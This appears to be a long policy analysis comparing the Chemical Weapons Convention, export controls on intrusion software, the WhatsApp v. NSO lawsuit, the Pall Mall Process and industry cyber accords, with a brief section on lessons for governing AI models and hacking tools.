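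American chemical companies were worried at first that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Their main lobby, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), had about 190 members, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The CMA decided to work with the negotiators and, over roughly two decades, helped them draft the rules on inspections and record-keeping.

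In the late 1980s several governments tested draft procedures through trial inspections at working plants. The trials could show whether inspectors could confirm what a plant was making, and what else outsiders might learn in the process. Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, told the Senate in 1997 that the industry had put the rules through "live-fire tests" and had also tested the declaration forms.

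The resulting treaty has an annex on confidentiality and lets a government negotiate which parts of a site inspectors see. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company, still feared that a visitor could copy its processes just by noting the equipment layout and temperatures. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department answered that officials would ask the company what it wanted to hide and write an agreement to keep inspectors away from it. This was possible because Dixie would only have to show that it was not making a Schedule 1 chemical, which does not require revealing how it makes its products.

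### Why the industry lobbied for ratification

The United States signed the treaty in 1993, but ratification needed a two-thirds vote of the Senate. In March 1997 a leader of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) complained that senators always seemed surprised that the chemical industry supported the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). Senior executives from DuPont, Dow and Monsanto were among those who signed the association's letter to the Senate that April.

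One reason was trade. From 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries required guarantees about their use. The Reagan and Bush administrations had insisted on these penalties, which would fall on American exporters if the United States did not join. The CMA estimated the possible loss at up to $600 million a year. That was only 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but complying was cheap. Biden said that only about 2,000 companies would have obligations, and that 90 per cent of them would just have to fill in a short form.

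American companies already worked under strict export controls, and Webber argued that the treaty would also bind their foreign competitors by making other countries do what the United States was doing. He also said that the industry had a special responsibility to stop people from turning its products into weapons. Some evidence suggests that companies took this responsibility seriously. In 1990 Occidental and Mobay refused to sell the US Army thionyl chloride, an ingredient it needed for nerve gas shells. However, the Army's orders were a tiny part of their business, so the refusal cost them little.

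Big companies' support made opponents suspicious. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, argued that large companies cope easily with regulation, which protects them from smaller rivals. Senator Jesse Helms pointed out that the CMA had 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses by the government's own estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* raised the possibility that the association wanted to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, which Webber angrily denied.

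Rumsfeld's argument was reasonable in general, but it did not fit this treaty well because the thresholds exempted most small firms. One businessman who testified against the treaty owned a company that, according to Biden, would never be inspected. An association of 260 mostly small chemical makers supported ratification, as did the main drug and biotechnology associations. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Ratifies CWC*, 1997).

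Congress weakened the treaty's inspections in the law that implements it in the United States. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

### What the inspections miss

Armies used chlorine in the First World War, but it is on no schedule because water companies and plastics makers need enormous quantities of it. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), which opposed ratification, objected that the treaty did not prohibit phosgene or hydrogen cyanide, two other gases used in that war. Companies may still make both, and report them under Schedule 3, but nobody may use them as weapons.

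The Syrian government took advantage of how common chlorine is. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that one of its helicopters dropped a pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. An earlier OPCW mission had identified it as an industrial chlorine cylinder. No routine inspection of a chlorine plant could have prevented this, since the plant would have been making a legal product with many legitimate uses.

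For more serious suspicions, a member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, public or private, and the accused government may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No member has ever demanded one. Doing so would risk exposing the government's intelligence sources, finding nothing and receiving a similar demand in return. The OPCW's own staff cannot start a challenge inspection. Arias said in March 2026 that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, and that the matter was up to the member states.

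Governments have committed the worst known violations. Syria joined in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons. In March 2026, more than a year after Assad's fall, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had found in Syria's declarations were still unresolved, and over a hundred sites might have been involved in the programme. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs that August, according to *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The other members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. They restored those rights in July 2026, according to *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s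 voting rights* (Euronews, 2026).

No public evidence traces these attacks to a commercial plant that OPCW inspectors had cleared. That may be because the inspections deter companies, or because a government that wants chemical weapons can build its own plant or fill its bombs with chlorine.

### What carries over to AI and hacking tools

The Convention's legal method is easy to apply to AI. Britain could require AI developers to file reports and admit foreign inspectors, much as it does with chemical companies. The treaty also shows that an industry may support such rules if it helps to write them, its competitors face them too, its trade secrets are protected, and it would lose sales if its country stayed outside the treaty.

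It is much less clear that AI companies would accept a comparable limit, because the chemical industry gave up little. The most dangerous chemicals have the least commercial value. Biden counted only eleven American facilities that Schedule 1 would cover, and the companies kept their main business. With general-purpose AI models, danger and commercial value tend to increase together. A model that is better at understanding and repairing software is usually also better at finding vulnerabilities in it, so removing the dangerous skill might ruin the product.

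In this respect such a model is more like chlorine than sarin, and the treaty deals with chlorine only by forbidding its use as a weapon. Governments could tolerate that gap because chlorine is a crude weapon, but they may be less willing to tolerate it for a model that can break into a bank. A developer can partly separate legitimate from harmful uses by filtering requests or reserving the strongest version for customers it has checked. That would resemble the treatment of Schedule 2 chemicals, which companies may sell but must account for. These controls would work only as long as users couldn't bypass the filters and only the developer had the weights.

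Some hacking tools fit the schedules better. Spyware that secretly takes over phones has few civilian uses, so it resembles a Schedule 1 chemical. But governments pay well for it, so its makers would lose much more from a ban than chemical companies did. Tools that security staff use to test their own networks are closer to Schedule 2. The treaty's quantity thresholds have no good equivalent for either kind of tool, because thirty tonnes of a chemical is far more dangerous than a gram, but one copy of a hacking tool may be enough to attack thousands of networks.

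Inspection would be harder too, since no laboratory test can show that a model is harmless. The chemical precedent gives some support to Baker's view that worries about secrecy need not rule out inspections. But a competitor that learned Dixie's temperatures would still have had to build a plant, while someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product.

The trade penalties worked because the members included nearly every important chemical producer. If the United States and its allies made a similar agreement on AI without China, countries that did not join could buy Chinese models instead.

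In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and rates AI as less favourable for coordination on most of them. The ratings are one researcher's qualitative judgements, but they fit what is known about the governments' motives. In 1990, before the Convention was finished, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Neither the United States nor Russia has shown a comparable wish to give up hacking.

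## Export controls on hacking tools and commercial spyware

No treaty limits the hacking tools a government may own. Governments have had slightly more success restricting who may buy them, first through export controls and later through voluntary codes for sellers. However, one of the strictest limits on any seller came from a lawsuit by the messaging service WhatsApp.

### The case against cyber arms control

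In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), Borghard and Lonergan, both research fellows at the US Army Cyber Institute, argued that traditional arms control methods do not work in cyberspace.

Hacking tools are harder for negotiators to measure than warheads, because a programmer can copy or rewrite a tool indefinitely, and a tool made for one target may be useless against another. The skill of a country's hackers is easier to judge than the size of its arsenal, but it is hard to see how a treaty could limit skill, particularly when people outside government have it too.

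Cheating would also be hard to detect. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, which would also show them how to attack those networks. The satellites used to check compliance with nuclear treaties only took pictures, whereas spying on a network requires breaking into it. A government that discovers an intruder cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack.

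Borghard and Lonergan also thought that hacking techniques change too fast for a treaty to keep up. New nuclear weapons took years to develop, often in view of the other side, which left time to adjust an agreement. Finally, a government that found a violation would have to work out who was responsible, convince the other parties and choose a proportionate punishment, perhaps long after the event.

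Governments disagree about what a cyber arms control treaty should cover. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control*, written soon after the Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's nuclear programme, notes that American strategists usually think of cyber weapons as code that damages computers. Russian doctrine also includes information that influences people's minds, and some governments consider uncensored access to the web a threat. A treaty against "information weapons" could therefore help them justify censorship.

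Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, accepted in *Is Cybersecurity Like Arms Control?* (2015), an article for The Huffington Post, that nobody could yet envisage an overall cyber arms control agreement, but he thought governments could still agree on some kinds of conduct. The first nuclear agreements, the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, were relatively easy to reach because they dealt with the environment and with third countries. Nye suggested starting with criminals and terrorists, whom all the major states want to stop, and expected agreement on espionage to take longer. He also warned that nuclear norms had taken about two decades to develop.

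Nye's view is compatible with most of what Borghard and Lonergan say, since they object mainly to limits on what states possess and also favour smaller steps to build confidence. Controls on sales of hacking tools looked like a promising step of this kind. A government may want to keep the tools from other countries even if it wants them for itself, and officials can examine the contract and the customer in a sale.

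### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. The members agree by consensus on lists of items, and each requires its own exporters to get a licence for them. The Arrangement replaced a Cold War committee of seventeen Western-aligned states whose members could veto each other's sales. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that the Arrangement has no such veto, so each government decides how strictly to apply the lists. Russia is a member, but China and Israel were not members as of 2019.

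In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the lists. France backed controls on systems that monitor internet traffic, after evidence emerged that a French company had supplied one to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Britain led the work on controls for hacking tools. It had in mind products such as FinFisher, spyware allegedly used against 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

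The new entry defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

Oddly, the entry did not require a licence for intrusion software itself. British officials told Privacy International that such a requirement would have hindered researchers who exchange samples of malicious software. It might also have meant that anybody who crossed a border with an infected laptop needed an export licence. The members decided to control the products and knowledge behind the software. For a product like FinFisher, the entry worked roughly like this:

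| Item | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| The program hidden on the victim's phone | No |
| The system that police use to install the program and send it commands | Yes |
| Technology required to develop intrusion software | Yes, unless it is public or basic scientific research |

The last line caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a vulnerability often writes an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of it, to prove the flaw is real. Explaining how the exploit works could also help someone develop intrusion software. The exception for public information is little help, because researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it.

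### The American draft of 2015

Britain and the rest of the European Union began applying the new controls at the start of 2015. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, had adopted them when the members announced them. In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, published a draft in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

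The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada. It covered penetration-testing products, which security staff use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks, and it counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence for any item that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. The draft also removed the usual exception for mass-market software and allowed officials to ask for an applicant's source code.

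Suppose a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's router and wrote an exploit to demonstrate it. Security companies feared that the researcher would need a licence to email the exploit to Germany, which the Bureau would presumably refuse because the flaw was a zero-day. The router would remain vulnerable. The Bureau denied that it meant to restrict such reports and published answers to common questions to reassure researchers.

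The answers did not satisfy Google. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at the company, wrote that the draft would force Google to request thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of licences. Its engineers discussed vulnerabilities across many countries in emails, bug-tracking systems and conversations, any of which might count as an export. Google had also paid more than $4 million to outside researchers around the world for reporting flaws. Martin and Willis wanted a permanent exemption for anyone who reports a bug to get it fixed, and they wanted global companies to be free to share information with their own engineers.

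The Federal Register (2015) recorded 264 comments on the draft. The Commerce Department withdrew it after almost unanimous opposition from security professionals, according to Reason's *The Economics of Software-Vulnerability Sales*.

American officials then tried to change the Wassenaar text. Their delegation included Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's first programme of rewards for reporting vulnerabilities and now ran her own security company, according to the security firm Pindrop's blog. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or responses to cyber incidents. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change. Its writer had worried that the old wording could stop defenders from sharing the tools that criminals use to control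 networks of infected computers.

The United States finally adopted the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which created an exception that lets companies export the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence. According to WorldECR's *BIS publishes interim rule on surveillance / cybersecurity products* (2021), exporters still need a licence for countries that raise national security or weapons concerns. They also need one for any customer they know will use the tool on other people's systems without permission. The rule focuses on the customers most likely to misuse the tools, unlike the 2015 draft, which treated almost every foreign customer as a potential problem.

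The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay recorded in Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022). That was more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. New START's limits took slightly less time to go from signature to full effect, although the Wassenaar decision, unlike New START, did not require members to dismantle missiles.

### Self-interest and sound engineering

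The companies had an interest in defeating the 2015 draft. Google wanted to avoid thousands of license applications, and the makers of penetration-testing products could have lost foreign sales to competitors in countries with looser rules. Vupen, which sold exploits to governments, claimed that the new controls covered all exploits, but never justified the claim to Privacy International despite several letters asking it to. Vupen may have believed the claim, but it also stood to gain if ordinary researchers thought the controls threatened them.

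But critics with no commercial interest raised similar objections. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the Bureau that its draft was too broad and vague, and that its published answers had fixed neither problem. The digital rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that the draft went further than the Wassenaar text required.

Privacy International's criticism of the American draft is the most persuasive because the group had campaigned for export controls on surveillance technology and still concluded that the draft needed work. British officials, who were applying the same Wassenaar entry, had told the group that nobody in Britain needed a licence to report a vulnerability, even a new one. This suggests that the worst problems came from the American draft rather than from the idea of controlling spyware, although Google thought that only a change to the Wassenaar text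 would solve them.

The companies' objection was mostly technically sound, though it also saved them money. The changes that followed support this view. Companies won exemptions for the activities they had raised concerns about, the control on spyware systems stayed in place, and the 2021 rule drew far less protest than there had been in 2015. Companies that wanted only to sell hacking tools freely would have had good reason to keep objecting.

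The companies' commercial interest may still explain why the government paid so much attention to the objection. Google had lawyers to write long comments, while an independent researcher might not have known that the Bureau was asking for comments.

The government also needed the industry's help to understand its own rule. In the draft, the Bureau wrote that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS" and asked companies how many licences they would need. Chemical companies had helped to test inspection procedures before governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, but according to Ruohonen and Kimppa, the Wassenaar members changed their lists without much public discussion beforehand. The members discovered the problem with vulnerability research afterwards and took four years to fix it.

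Even well-written export controls have limited reach. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that a company denied an export licence in one country may be able to make the sale through a subsidiary in another. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, said in 2015 that it was complying with the European controls, and German officials confirmed receiving licence applications for spyware. However, a licensing system stops a sale only if the government wants to stop it, and the government may be willing to approve a sale to a friendly police force.

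### Spyware companies and the US Entity List

Commercial spyware companies find or buy exploits, combine them into a product and sell it mainly to governments, often to police forces and intelligence agencies that could not build such a tool themselves. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities across 42 countries, including investors and individuals as well as the companies that make spyware.

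The best-known of these companies is NSO Group, an Israeli firm whose product, Pegasus, can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything, letting the operator read messages and listen through the microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments for use against crime and terrorism, but researchers have repeatedly found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and political opponents. Israel's defence ministry licenses the exports, so the Israeli government is the one best able to limit NSO, but it also has diplomatic reasons to let friendly countries buy Pegasus.

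The United States cannot revoke an Israeli export licence. In November 2021 it put NSO on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled technology. The listing restricts what NSO can buy, whereas most export controls restrict what a company sells. NSO could still sell Pegasus under the listing, but American hardware and software became harder for it to get, and the listing signalled to banks and investors that dealing with the company was risky. The listing was still in place in June 2026, when The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) described NSO as blacklisted by the US government.

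### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had acted against NSO two years before the US government did. In May 2019 NSO used a vulnerability in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp fixed the flaw that month and sued NSO in a federal court in California in October.

NSO argued that it had worked for foreign governments and therefore shared their immunity from American lawsuits. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. If NSO had won, the owner of an American service could not have sued a company for hacking it on behalf of a foreign government.

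*WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken federal and Californian laws against hacking, as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. The laws applied to NSO, an Israeli company working for foreign governments, because it had sent messages through WhatsApp's servers in California 43 times in May 2019.

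In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. That October, Judge Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was excessive and reduced it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. A penalty that small would hardly deter a company that charges governments millions of dollars for its product.

The injunction she issued at the same time was a much more serious limit. It permanently forbids NSO to create WhatsApp accounts, or to develop, use or sell any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, without WhatsApp's written permission. NSO must also destroy its existing code for this purpose and the data it took. Arms control experts have long doubted that anyone could ban the development of a hacking tool, but the judge did so for one company and one target.

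The court order against NSO has been difficult to enforce. On 8 June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had sent people malicious links through WhatsApp. The evidence came from one Meta investigator, Andrew Blaich, who had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not tell the court exactly what those features were, because it feared that spyware companies would learn how to hide them.

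On 16 October 2026 Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She found that WhatsApp had not provided the "clear and convincing evidence" that the law requires, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding details, as quoted in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry".

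WhatsApp can see far more of what happens on its network than any outside inspector could, but it still has to prove a violation to someone else, which can mean revealing sensitive information. Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 because it feared exposing "vital security information". Governments face the same dilemma over challenge inspections of chemical sites.

The injunction also covers only NSO and only WhatsApp. NSO may still look for flaws in other companies' products, and other spyware companies may still attack WhatsApp, although they now know that it might sue them. WhatsApp noticed the attack, paid for six years of litigation and asked for a remedy that no government had sought, but it relied on hacking laws that Congress and California had passed and on a court that could give orders to NSO.

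### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort on commercial hacking tools, in London in February 2024. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta joined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. The spyware companies with the worst reputations did not attend the launch. Technology companies had also tried to write their own cyber norms.

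Participants in the Pall Mall Process produced a voluntary code of practice for states in Paris in April 2025, and 27 countries have signed it. Governments that support the code say they will consider the risk of human rights abuses before they license an export, and will license sales only to a specific user for a lawful purpose. They also promise to look for ways to exclude irresponsible companies from government contracts, and to use criminal proceedings or financial and travel restrictions against people who profit from abuse. Many of the commitments are only to "explore opportunities", which a government could fulfil without changing its policy.

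Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that the guidelines ask companies to vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse and monitor for abuses. Under the guidelines, companies should stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, but they need only "consider" compensating or otherwise helping victims.

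Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines. The 14 included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. There is no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, and no industry organisation endorsed them. By then NSO had been under a court order for more than a year.

Krapiva had wanted mandatory kill switches, which would let a company disable its spyware after a sale, and stronger checks on customers. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), she said the guidelines reflected the often contradictory views of the states, companies and campaigners who had negotiated them. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, saw good momentum but no clear way to track what each country was doing to keep its promises.

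Nye advised starting with criminals and terrorists because every major state would like to stop them. Spyware companies are a harder target because many of the governments that would have to restrict them are also their customers. In 2025, some participants complained that Britain and France wanted to limit other countries' access to hacking tools while promoting their own industries.

Governments have a good deal of influence over spyware companies if they choose to use it, because a company that loses its government contracts has few lawful customers left. A shared refusal to buy from companies that tolerate abuse could therefore hurt them more than a $4 million award. This refusal would also be easier to check than most cyber agreements, since a government can look up its own contracts. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) aims to help countries that support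 the code apply their existing licensing laws to these tools. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls on states to go further and work towards binding, enforceable rules.

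## Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention and the companies' own accords

Seven years before the Pall Mall Process began, Microsoft proposed a treaty that would have set binding limits on government hacking and protected civilians from cyberattacks by governments in peacetime. No government took it up. Microsoft and dozens of other companies then wrote their own promises and tried to join the United Nations talks on how states should behave in cyberspace.

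### Microsoft's proposal

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention at a security conference in San Francisco in February 2017. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, and Smith wanted an equivalent for peacetime. North Korea had hacked Sony in 2014 in retaliation for a film, and hackers had recently interfered in elections. In Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), Smith argued that governments were now attacking civilians in peacetime, and that their targets, from cables to laptops, were private property.

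Governments would promise not to attack companies or critical infrastructure, and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would help companies detect attacks and recover from them. They would also have to report any vulnerability they found to the manufacturer, and could not keep it secret, sell it or use it.

Smith proposed an independent organisation that would investigate attacks and publish the evidence of which government was responsible. Its experts would come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the comparison is loose because the Agency's inspectors check a country's uranium before anything has gone wrong, whereas the new body would start work after an attack. Smith also did not propose a right to enter the suspect's territory. The organisation would more closely resemble the investigations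 of chemical attacks in Syria, which did not stop the attacks.

Under Microsoft's proposal, companies would act as "a neutral Digital Switzerland", protecting customers everywhere and helping no one carry out attacks. They would commit to this in a pledge to one another, separate from the treaty that would bind governments.

The rule on vulnerabilities was the most demanding for governments. Three months after the speech, the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows, using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. *Privatized Cybersecurity Law* (Kilovaty, 2020) reports that the worm hit about 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including as many as 70,000 in Britain's National Health Service. Smith's proposed treaty would have required the agency to report the flaw on discovering it.

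### Why no treaty followed

In April 2017 the G7 countries issued a declaration on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Smith (2017) called it "an encouraging step forward", but it was voluntary. In June a UN group of government experts, which was trying to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations, broke up without a report.

According to the accounts Kilovaty cites, the United States wanted the group to work out how the laws of war limit cyber operations during a conflict. Russia and China thought this would legitimise such operations, and wanted to focus on preventing them. The two sides also disagreed about whether the subject includes online content, as they do over cyber weapons.

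Smith's proposed treaty also conflicted with American policy. American diplomats had been promoting voluntary norms as an alternative to a treaty, and Smith was asking them to make those norms binding. In November 2017 the White House published the rules its agencies use to decide whether to report a vulnerability or keep it, a choice the treaty would have taken away.

Microsoft soon lowered its aims. A December 2017 post, listed in Microsoft's *Digital Geneva Convention*, recommended norms as a way to make progress towards a treaty. The following April, Microsoft's *34 companies stand up for cybersecurity with a tech accord* (2018) described the convention as "a long-term goal".

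Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Tulsa, also thinks the idea was legally misguided. The law of war allows attacks on military targets and some harm to nearby civilians. Human rights law protects civilians better in peacetime, so applying the rules of war then could legalize some attacks that are now illegal. This is a good objection to the treaty's name but a weaker one to its contents, because Smith's list of duties had no exception for military necessity.

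### What the Cybersecurity Tech Accord promises

On 17 April 2018, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They included Arm, Cisco, Facebook, HP, Microsoft, Nokia and Oracle (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection*, 2018). Apple, Google and Amazon did not sign, Rafia Shaikh reported on the technology site Wccftech. Their absence left a large gap because many phones and cloud services depend on them.

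The Cybersecurity Tech Accord had 150 signatories in 2026, according to its *Year 8 Report*, fewer than the 162 it had announced earlier. Sixty per cent are in North America, and only 5 per cent, or seven or eight companies, are in the Asia-Pacific region.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord commits its signatories to four principles. They will protect all their users, whoever the attacker is, and oppose attacks on innocent citizens and enterprises. They will also help users and developers improve their security, and work with one another and with researchers to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

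The only limit on what a company may do for a government is in the second principle, under which signatories will not help governments "launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises". Smith had proposed a much broader promise in Geneva five months earlier. CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith adds Cyber Red Cross to his Digital Geneva Convention call* (2017) quotes it as a promise not to "help any government attack anyone anywhere". Some reports described the Accord as if it made the broader promise. World Economic Forum's *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks* (2018) called it a pledge not to assist any government in offensive attacks.

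Under the Accord, a signatory could help the US military shut down a ransomware gang's servers, because the gang is not innocent. It could apparently also help disable an enemy's air defences, because an air force is neither a citizen nor an enterprise. An attack on a bank that holds money for the enemy's army is harder to judge. The Accord does not define "innocent", so the company would have to decide for itself whether the bank is innocent, probably relying on information from the government that wants the attack.

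PC Gamer's *Dozens of tech firms sign pact promising to protect citizens from cyberattacks* noted that the Accord's promise also did not seem to cover the kind of surveillance that Edward Snowden had revealed. The Accord does not stop a company from selling ordinary software and cloud services to armed forces that also hack. It sets no penalty for breaking the promise, and signatories report on their own progress.

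The Cybersecurity Tech Accord has since described its promise in several ways. Its *Year 7 Report* says the companies committed "to not participate in offensive cyber operations", which is stricter than the text they signed. The group's current description of its values is milder, promising only not to "knowingly" undermine online security.

In August 2026 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord tried to be more precise. Its *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures* says that companies do not conduct offensive operations. But it treats "government-led disruption under clear legal authority" as a separate matter, and accepts that companies may give lawful technical help with it.

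OODA Loop's *Weaponizing the Private Sector* described reports that a draft American cyber strategy would involve companies in offensive operations. The final version, published in March 2026, promised incentives for companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks", as quoted in *Cyber Offense*. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, has said that the government is not asking companies to conduct offensive operations. The August statement lets signatories cooperate with much of this strategy while keeping the words "no offense", and its timing suggests that this was a reason for it.

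### The Paris Call and the Global Commission

The Tech Accord contains promises by companies only. In November 2018, President Emmanuel Macron of France launched a broader text, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, whose nine principles were open to governments, companies and campaign groups to sign. More than fifty governments signed at the start, as did Google, which had not signed the Tech Accord. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China did not.

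The Paris Call asks signatories to protect elections, critical infrastructure and the basic workings of the internet. It also opposes "hack back", in which a company breaks into an attacker's systems in retaliation. Companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord support this rule, and the group's *Cyber Hygiene Compendium* (2020) gives examples of the "active defense" they use instead.

The Dutch foreign minister launched the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of experts, four days after Smith's speech. Its members included Joseph Nye and the Microsoft executive Scott Charney. It proposed eight norms before it closed in 2019. The best known is that neither states nor anyone else should damage the "public core" of the internet, such as the systems that route traffic and translate names into addresses.

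The Commission asked more of companies than Smith's treaty would have. It wanted the makers of important products to take reasonable steps to remove significant vulnerabilities, and to be open about how they did it. It asked less of governments, which could keep a vulnerability secret after a review if they normally disclosed the ones they found.

Neither text is binding, but the public core norm has had some influence. The Paris Call repeated it, and in 2019 the European Union gave its cybersecurity agency the task of supporting the security of the public core.

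### Companies at the United Nations

Companies found the UN talks harder to influence. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* counts six rounds of expert groups since 2004, followed by two working groups open to every state. During the second working group, which ended in July 2025, Russia blocked many outside organisations, including companies, from the formal meetings, and Ukraine blocked several Russian organisations.

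A permanent body called the Global Mechanism has replaced the working groups and held its first substantive session in July 2026. Only states make decisions, and they must all agree. The rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, allow any state to object to an outside organisation taking part, without giving a reason. The chair can then hold informal consultations for up to three months, but cannot overrule the objection. Organisations that are admitted may speak after the states have finished, if there is time.

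Hakmeh and Kaspar counted objections to 50 of the 92 organisations that applied (*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, 2026). Russia alone objected to 43 of them, including cybersecurity companies, universities and think tanks. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) gives 43 objections among 70 applicants, probably because it covers a different set of organisations. By either count, more than half of the applications failed.

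Hakmeh and Kaspar work for organisations that were on the list, so they are not neutral, but they rightly point out that wealthy governments can consult their own companies, while poorer ones depend more on the experts who come to the meetings. Microsoft and the Tech Accord signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which asked states to explain their objections and noted that the objections do not apply to the Mechanism's informal working groups.

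A seat at treaty negotiations may matter less than the companies think. The American chemical industry shaped the Chemical Weapons Convention by working with government negotiators, and technology companies can advise their own governments in the same way. This approach works better for Microsoft than for a company whose government has little influence or does not want its advice.

NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association, says that Russia's delegation pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord opposes a treaty proposed by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which it says would give governments sweeping powers over the internet and data. Microsoft asked for a treaty in 2017 but belongs to this group, which opposes the main one now proposed. These positions are compatible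 because Smith's treaty would have restricted governments, while the Russian one would strengthen their control. The Tech Accord also complains that democratic governments have no agenda of their own that could compete with that treaty.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The companies also opposed the Convention against Cybercrime, a treaty that the UN did complete. It requires states to outlaw offences such as breaking into computer systems and to help one another collect electronic evidence, but it does not limit hacking by governments. Collecting evidence often means ordering a company to preserve a customer's data, hand it over or record traffic as it passes.

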